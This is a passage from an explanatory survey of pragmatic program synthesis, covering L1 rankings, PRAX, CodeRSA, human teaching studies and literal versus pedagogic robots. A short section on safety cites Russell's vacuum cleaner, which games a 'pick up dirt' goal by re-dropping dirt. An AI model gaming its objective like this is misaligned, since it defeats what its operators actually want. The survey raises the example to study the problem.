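h5 has the smallest Z, so it beats every other segment after any single example that fits it. Z measures how much a user could reveal about a segment. All four true statements about h5 are weak ones that leave six candidates, so a user who means h5 has no choice but to make one of them. A user who means cell 1 alone has three stronger statements available and would probably have used one.

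### Why two examples are different

With two examples, no fixed ranking can reproduce L1 in the four-cell game, because L1's ranking depends on the order in which the user gives the examples. L1 ranks h2 above h6 if the user marks cell 2 and then cell 3 as occupied, but h6 above h2 if the user marks cell 3 first. Pu and colleagues call such reversals cycles, and the number of cycles limits how closely any global ranking can match L1.

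The proof for one example also shows where the reversals come from. Write Z(h | u₁) for the same sum calculated after the first example, using only the programs that still fit and the examples that the user has not yet given. For programs that fit both examples,

L1(h | u₁, u₂) is proportional to 1 / (Z(h) × Z(h | u₁))

The second example, u₂, does not appear on the right-hand side. It removes the programs that contradict it but does not change the order of the others. After the user marks cell 2, the product in the denominator is 3/4 × 5/6 = 0.625 for h2 and 3/4 × 13/12 = 0.8125 for h6, so L1 will prefer h2 to h6 after any second example that fits both. With longer lists, too, the latest example only removes programs, and the earlier examples determine the order of the rest.

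The theorem also explains why the order effect disappears if the user chooses both examples together, since each pair then counts as a single larger example.

This weakens the 2020 paper's claim that L1 is "a qualitatively different inductive bias" from the priors of earlier synthesizers. For the first example, L1 is equivalent to a prior. After that, it behaves like a prior that the synthesizer recalculates between examples, which a fixed prior can't reproduce. The recalculation seems to matter fairly little in practice. On the recordings of people working with L1, the better fixed ranking kept 94% of L1's advantage over L0 on the grid and 80% with regular expressions. The method is still distinctive because it derives its preference from the examples that users could have given.

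### Training on examples that models choose for each other

A global ranking still requires running exact L1 over the whole domain in advance. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) avoids exact L1 with a method called PRAX. It starts by training two copies of a small language model on randomly generated data. One copy, the listener, learns to write programs from examples, and the other, the speaker, learns to write examples for programs.

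The two models then produce better training data for each other. Given a target program, the speaker proposes some examples and the listener proposes some rival programs. The procedure builds a small table of which examples fit which programs and uses the S1 calculation to pick the example that best singles out the target. It adds this example to the list and repeats. After collecting lists for 1,024 programs, it retrains both models on all the data so far and begins another round. The final synthesizer samples 500 programs, discards those that contradict the user's examples, and returns the one the listener scores highest, without doing any pragmatic calculation while the user waits.

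Eleven people tested PRAX on realistic regular expressions, with up to ten examples for each.

| Synthesizer | Expressions | Success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal (random examples only) | 109 | 43.4% | 4.7 points |
| Tuned on examples that people wrote | 113 | 58.7% | 4.7 points |
| PRAX | 118 | 66.1% | 4.3 points |

In one case, the target was a 4 followed by two or more As. The literal model inferred a 4 followed by one or more As. PRAX inferred the correct pattern, apparently because a user who wanted to allow a single A would have included the string 4A.

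PRAX's lead over the literal model is several times the standard error, but its lead over the model tuned on people's examples is not. Vaduguru and colleagues write in their introduction that PRAX outperforms the tuned model, but in the abstract and conclusion they write only that PRAX matches it, and the results support only this weaker claim. Matching the tuned model is still a good result, because that model had learned from 400 expressions with examples that people had written for the purpose. PRAX did use a little human data, since Vaduguru and colleagues chose which round's model to keep by testing the candidates on 40 further expressions with human examples.

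### From examples to requests in English

People now describe programs in words more often than by example, and there is no finite list of the other requests a user could have made in words. Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, build a short list for each request. Their method, CodeRSA, has a language model write ten candidate programs and then describe what each one does. The descriptions stand in for other requests the user might have made.

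CodeRSA then compares the candidates in pairs. Let I₀ be the user's request, Iᵢ the description of candidate cᵢ, and L(I, c) the log-probability that the model gives to program c after reading I. Candidate cᵢ beats cⱼ if

[L(I₀, cᵢ) − L(Iⱼ, cᵢ)] − [L(I₀, cⱼ) − L(Iᵢ, cⱼ)] > 0

The first bracket measures how much better the request identifies cᵢ than the rival's description does, and the second measures the same for cⱼ. A candidate's score combines its share of wins with its average log-probability under the request and all ten descriptions.

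Running the full speaker-and-listener calculation on the ten candidates did worse than CodeRSA in the settings where Cao and colleagues tried it, although it is closer to the original model. They suggest two reasons. Several descriptions may be paraphrases of one another, and each adds to the speaker's normalising sum as if it were a distinct alternative. The candidates also all come from the same request, so they all have a fairly high probability under it, which makes the differences between them hard to detect.

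In the current version of the paper, revised in May 2026, Cao and colleagues test CodeRSA on three sets of Python tasks (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench) with four models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. CodeRSA picked a correct program more often than any other selection method in 10 of the 12 combinations. Averaged over all 12, it was 5.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most probable candidate given the request, and 2.2 points more accurate than the best rival method for each combination. In the other two combinations, both with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, it lost to a method that favours candidates resembling the others.

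It is less clear how much of this gain comes from pragmatic reasoning. In 6 of the 12 combinations, the pairwise contests alone did worse than taking the most probable candidate. The average log-probability alone also did worse than the combined score in every combination, so some of the gain may come from combining two imperfect scores. CodeRSA is also slow. In one test it took 3.16 seconds per task, against 0.22 for taking the most probable candidate, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of candidates. An earlier attempt to use pragmatic reasoning for spreadsheet formulas found no benefit.

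Two papers from 2026 extend both approaches to ordinary language. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* uses language models to generate the alternatives a pragmatic model needs, much as CodeRSA does. *PragReST* trains models to reason about what a speaker could have said instead, using data the models generate themselves, an approach similar to PRAX.

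In programming by example, L1 would add nothing to Chan and Cotterell's synthesizer, which asks the user questions. The intended program determines the answer to each question, so the user makes no choice from which a synthesizer could infer anything more.

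## What the method assumes about people who specify tasks

The argument for treating a user's examples as deliberate choices has three premises: people choose examples to inform, they choose them roughly as the modelled user S1 does, and a synthesizer loses little if it is wrong about how they choose. There is strong evidence that people try to inform, but weaker evidence that they do so as S1 does. How much harm an error does depends largely on whether anyone notices it.

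### Do people choose what to say in order to inform?

Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, studied how people instruct each other in ordinary language. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A describer saw the examples and explained the rule in words. A builder then saw only the explanation and a new grid. For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description led a builder to the right answer. They called the resulting dataset LARC.

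Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions. Steps that a builder could carry out were only about as common as framing and validation. Framing tells the builder which concepts matter, and validation gives the builder a way to check the result. Describers also restated steps in different words. Framing, validation and restatements are meant for a reader who might misunderstand, and a synthesizer that translates each phrase into code will mistranslate them. The best synthesizer in the study solved 22 of 183 test puzzles given both the words and the examples. No synthesizer solved more than one from the words alone.

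The study may overstate how much framing people offer unprompted, because the form that describers filled in had a section for what the builder should expect to see, which more or less asks for framing. People who try to be informative also don't always succeed, and builders produced the right grid only about half the time.

LARC studies words, but people also choose examples carefully. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, showed 18 students a series of rectangles and asked them to pick two points that would help a learner find each one. Adjusted for area, the corners received 0.87 of the points inside the rectangle. When students picked points outside, they nearly always picked them close to the edge. Pu and colleagues' participants also marked corners for L1, but they could see how the robot responded. Shafto's students had no partner and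 no feedback, so they can't have learned the habit from a machine.

People seem to choose informative examples only when they know someone will learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had people cross a grid of coloured tiles, where stepping on some colours lost them points. People who were only earning points took efficient routes. Those who knew that another person would learn from their route made detours over the safe colours and sometimes looped back over them. The method's assumption may therefore fail for a spreadsheet user who fills in the first row without meaning to teach the software.

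### Do they choose the way S1 does?

Pu and colleagues make two claims about users that are easy to confuse. They claim that people naturally assume a pragmatic listener, and that users quickly pick up the synthesizer's conventions through human learning, which a footnote calls "far more powerful than machine learning". If people generally assume a pragmatic listener, L1 should help with the first example from someone who has never used the system. If they learn the convention from feedback, S1 needn't match their behavior at the outset, but the benefit won't carry over to settings where people give their examples once and leave.

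Corner-marking supports the general habit, but people also do things that S1 leaves out. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 participants to teach four regular expressions to a friend by writing strings, again with no machine responding. Participants often gave a string that matched, such as 12345, followed by a near copy that did not, such as 1234A. Strings within two edits of each other formed an average of 3.27 clusters per participant and rule, compared with about five expected by chance. S1 might well choose a near miss, but only because of the programs that string rules out. It does not account for the benefit of putting a near miss next to the string it resembles, although the teacher presumably wants the learner to notice the contrast.

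Ouyang and Frank then gave these strings to a literal and a pragmatic learner, each choosing between the right expression and two similar ones. The pragmatic learner generally did better, in one case giving the right answer a probability of 0.8 where the literal learner gave it 0.25. But its advantage depended on α, the power to which the modelled teacher's preferences are raised, and at α = 1 the two learners did about equally well.

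S1 effectively has α = 1, since it chooses examples in proportion to L0's probabilities. In the four-cell game, setting α to 2 would raise L1's probability for cells 2–3 from 0.31 to 0.40 after the user marks the two middle cells, and lower its probability for the full row from 0.19 to 0.14. Raising α makes a stronger assumption about how users choose examples, which improves L1's guesses more if the assumption is right but harms them more if it is wrong.

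Two recent studies suggest that no single model of the user will be enough. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked people to teach three short bead patterns by making one necklace containing all three. A model much like S1 predicted the necklaces better than random choice did, but learners did best with necklaces that people had made. Adding a preference for laying out the patterns from left to right improved the model's fit. The human teachers apparently expected learners to read a necklace like a line of text, an expectation that a table of consistent programs does not capture.

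Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, compared language models with people on a task where the teacher sees a learner's route through a network and reveals one missing link. Human scores fell into two groups, which fits a mixture of people who work out what the learner doesn't know and people who use a rule of thumb, such as pointing to the largest reward. Most of the language models behaved most like an ideal teacher that reasons about the learner's knowledge. So a modelled user like S1 might describe another machine better than it describes many people.

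### What a wrong assumption costs

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a literal human for a pedagogic one or the reverse. A literal human simply pursues a goal, while a pedagogic human acts to reveal the goal to a literal robot. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot, the counterpart of L1, assumes the human is pedagogic.

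Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human strategy H and a robot strategy R earn together, such as the chance that the robot identifies the goal. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal pair and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic pair. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is a best response to H₁, so no other robot does better with that human. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when working with R₀. The third holds because R₀ is a best response to H₀. So a pedagogic robot with a literal human can never do better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

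The four-cell game shows how the loss arises. Suppose someone has the full row in mind and marks two cells at random, which happen to be the middle two. L1 gives the full row a probability of 0.19, while L0 gives it 0.25. If each has to return a single guess, L1 always returns cells 2–3, which is wrong, whereas L0 is right a quarter of the time.

This loss disappears, however, when averaged over all ten segments. Every segment has four true examples, so a user who picks among them at random is equally likely to give a particular pair for any segment that fits it. Every consistent guess is then equally likely to be right, and L1 gains back on cells 2–3 what it loses on the full row. The same is true of the grid patterns, each of which has 49 true examples. Milli and Dragan write that the pedagogic robot with a literal human "always" does worse, but their inequalities allow ties, and random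 users produce a tie here. L1 does harm if users choose systematically but not as S1 does, or if they often want programs that L1 ranks low. Hocquette and colleagues' participant, who taught "return the last element" with two lists of the same length, may be an example of the first case.

Nor does the ranking settle which robot to build. Part of the gap between the two mismatches exists because one of them has a human who is helping. If a share p of users are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot is better on average when

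p × [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) × [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)]

The proof shows that neither bracket is negative, but it says nothing about which is larger. That has to come from data.

The pedagogic robot fares worse in Milli and Dragan's data than in their theorem. They took the routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment and had each robot infer which of the three tile colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were just earning points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with the people who were teaching, although it had done better with simulated teachers. The difference with real teachers was not significant.

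One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. They conclude that people must also depart from the model in other ways, and that the literal robot handles those departures better.

This doesn't quite settle how well L1 works, because L0 is much easier to beat than Milli and Dragan's literal robot. Their robot assumes that people head efficiently for points, so it already learns something from a detour, whereas L0 assumes nothing about why the user picked an example. That is probably part of why L1 beat L0 in the replay study, even on examples that people had chosen for L0.

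Milli and Dragan prove that one model of people can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring goals. In their example, two goals A and B can each lead to the same ambiguous demonstration. Given this demonstration, the more accurate model assigns the two goals equal probability. The less accurate one overestimates how often B leads to it, and so favours B. Over the three ambiguous cases in the data, one from A and two from B, the accurate model gives the true goals a joint probability of 1/8, or 0.125, and the other gives them 4/27, or 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent that would make the second figure 0.099 and reverse the result.) But the data contain twice as many cases of B as of A, while both models use a prior that treats the goals as equally common. With a prior that matched the data, the accurate model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128, so the example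 is a warning about wrong priors as much as about wrong models of people.

### When the user can correct the guess

A wrong guess arguably matters little if the user can see it. In the grid study, the robot displayed its guess after every symbol. In the four-cell game, someone who wants the full row but sees only two cells filled can correct the guess with two more examples, one at each end.

This works if the user can check the whole result before it has any effect. The user can see a whole grid pattern at a glance, but a program that turns "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram" might go wrong only in row 800 of a spreadsheet. A program that deletes files or sends messages might do damage before anyone checks it. If the user gives all the examples in advance and leaves, nobody is there to make the correction.

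The machine also has to be able to use the correction. L1 can, because it rules out any guess that an example contradicts. Corrections in words and sketches are not guaranteed to rule out a wrong guess, and they are a large part of Pu's current work. Pu leads the Natural Programming Lab at Nanyang Technological University, which studies how people and machines repair misunderstandings, form conventions and develop a shared understanding of a task. Pu writes in *I make programming communicative* that a human programmer can infer latent goals but can also "interact to repair misunderstandings".

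In *mrCAD*, McCarthy, Vaduguru and colleagues (2025), with Pu as senior author, collected 6,082 games in which one person guided another towards a target drawing made of lines, circles and arcs. Only the guide could see the target, and they could write, sketch or do both. In a preliminary experiment, some pairs had three short rounds and others had one long round with the same total time. The pairs with three rounds made more accurate final drawings, so being able to respond to a first attempt helped more than having longer to compose the instructions.

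McCarthy and colleagues then had language models carry out the recorded instructions. They measured how much of the remaining distance to the target each response removed.

| Who carried out the instruction | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | −12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | −5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the games | 47% | −2% |

The models made useful first drafts, but when they tried to follow a correction, they made the drawing worse on average. Training on the games improved first drafts a lot, but later rounds still made the drawings slightly worse on average. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that models have few corrections to learn from because people post finished work online but seldom the corrections that led to it. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

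### Literal machines as a safety problem

Three years before the NeurIPS paper, Long Ouyang argued for pragmatic synthesis as a safety measure in an interview with Davey (2017), *How to Design AIs That Understand What Humans Want*. The Future of Life Institute, which funded Ouyang and Frank's study, published the article. The worry is that machines that take commands literally will cause harm as they gain responsibility in finance or military operations. One example, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to pick up as much dirt as possible and keeps dropping and picking up the same dirt. Ouyang wanted to build a synthesizer that would work out what its operators meant. The 2020 paper cites neither the article nor the study.

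Ouyang illustrates the idea with the strings A, AAA and AAAAA. People infer that the rule is an odd number of As, because otherwise AA or AAAA would probably have appeared. But a listener can reach the same conclusion without assuming that the user is trying to help, only that the user draws examples from the strings that fit the rule. Suppose the strings can have up to five As. Someone who means "any number of As" and picks three different strings at random will pick these three only one time in ten, whereas someone who means "an odd number" will always pick them, because no others fit.

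In the vacuum cleaner example, a pragmatic listener might reason that anyone who wanted the same dirt moved repeatedly would have said so more clearly. The better reason to reject that reading is that nobody wants it, but the 2020 model doesn't account for this because its prior treats all programs as equally likely to be wanted. Pragmatic reasoning could therefore remove some literal misreadings, but it can't replace knowledge of what people value.

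Making machines easier to instruct can also be dangerous. Acquaviva and colleagues mention the risk of non-experts operating safety-critical equipment in natural language. L1 at least never chooses a program that contradicts an example, but a system that infers intentions from ordinary language has no such firm limit.

Pu and colleagues end the 2020 paper by saying that a system able to adapt to its user during use would be even more valuable, and that machines should be able to acquire knowledge "from pedagogy and communication". Milli and Dragan would instead make robots easier for people to teach, and suggest that simpler robots might be better for this reason. These aims can conflict, because a synthesizer that keeps revising its model of the user is harder for the user to learn. Pu and colleagues attribute L1's success partly to users learning its conventions.

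### Guessing or asking

Language models may already draw many of the inferences that L1 was designed to add. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests them with a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale, such as from 0 (hot) to 100 (cold). "Early winter" was a clue for 70. The strongest models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, guessed the numbers about as accurately as people did. Adding an explicit speaker-and-listener calculation did not significantly improve their guesses, but it did help models choose clues, which suggests that they were better at interpreting clues than at giving them.

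The models' guesses also varied less than people's. This could be a serious fault in a synthesizer, because a system that is overconfident in one reading has no reason to check it with the user.

A system should often check what the user meant. In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) judged 57% of 155 chart requests ambiguous, even though the requests came from a benchmark whose makers had tried to keep its problems unambiguous. About three quarters of the ambiguous requests were underspecified, mostly because they left out, or only partly described, a setting that differed from the default, such as marker shape or legend position.

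Pragmatic inference can go wrong when a user wants an unusual marker in a chart but forgets to say so. A listener who assumes a careful speaker will wrongly take the user's silence as evidence for the default marker, whereas asking would get the right answer. İnan and colleagues found that a clarifying dialogue made the code more accurate, although a language model played the user and could see the intended chart. Real users may be less patient, or may not know what they want until they see a first version.

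The four-cell game illustrates how much asking the user questions can help. After the user marks the two middle cells, L1's best guess has a 31% chance of being right if users choose as S1 does. Asking whether cell 1 is occupied raises this to 59%, and also asking about cell 4 identifies the segment for certain. The two answers would identify it even if the user had marked the middle cells at random, because they don't depend on any theory of how people choose examples.

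Each question takes up the user's time. When the result is easy to inspect and correct, as on the grid, showing a guess is usually quicker and tells the user more. Asking is better when a mistake would be serious or hard to spot, or when the user probably never considered the missing detail. To tell these cases apart, a system has to detect when it lacks information. The Natural Programming Lab's 2026 benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings tests this ability, and leading models still do worse than people at judging when to answer "I don't know".
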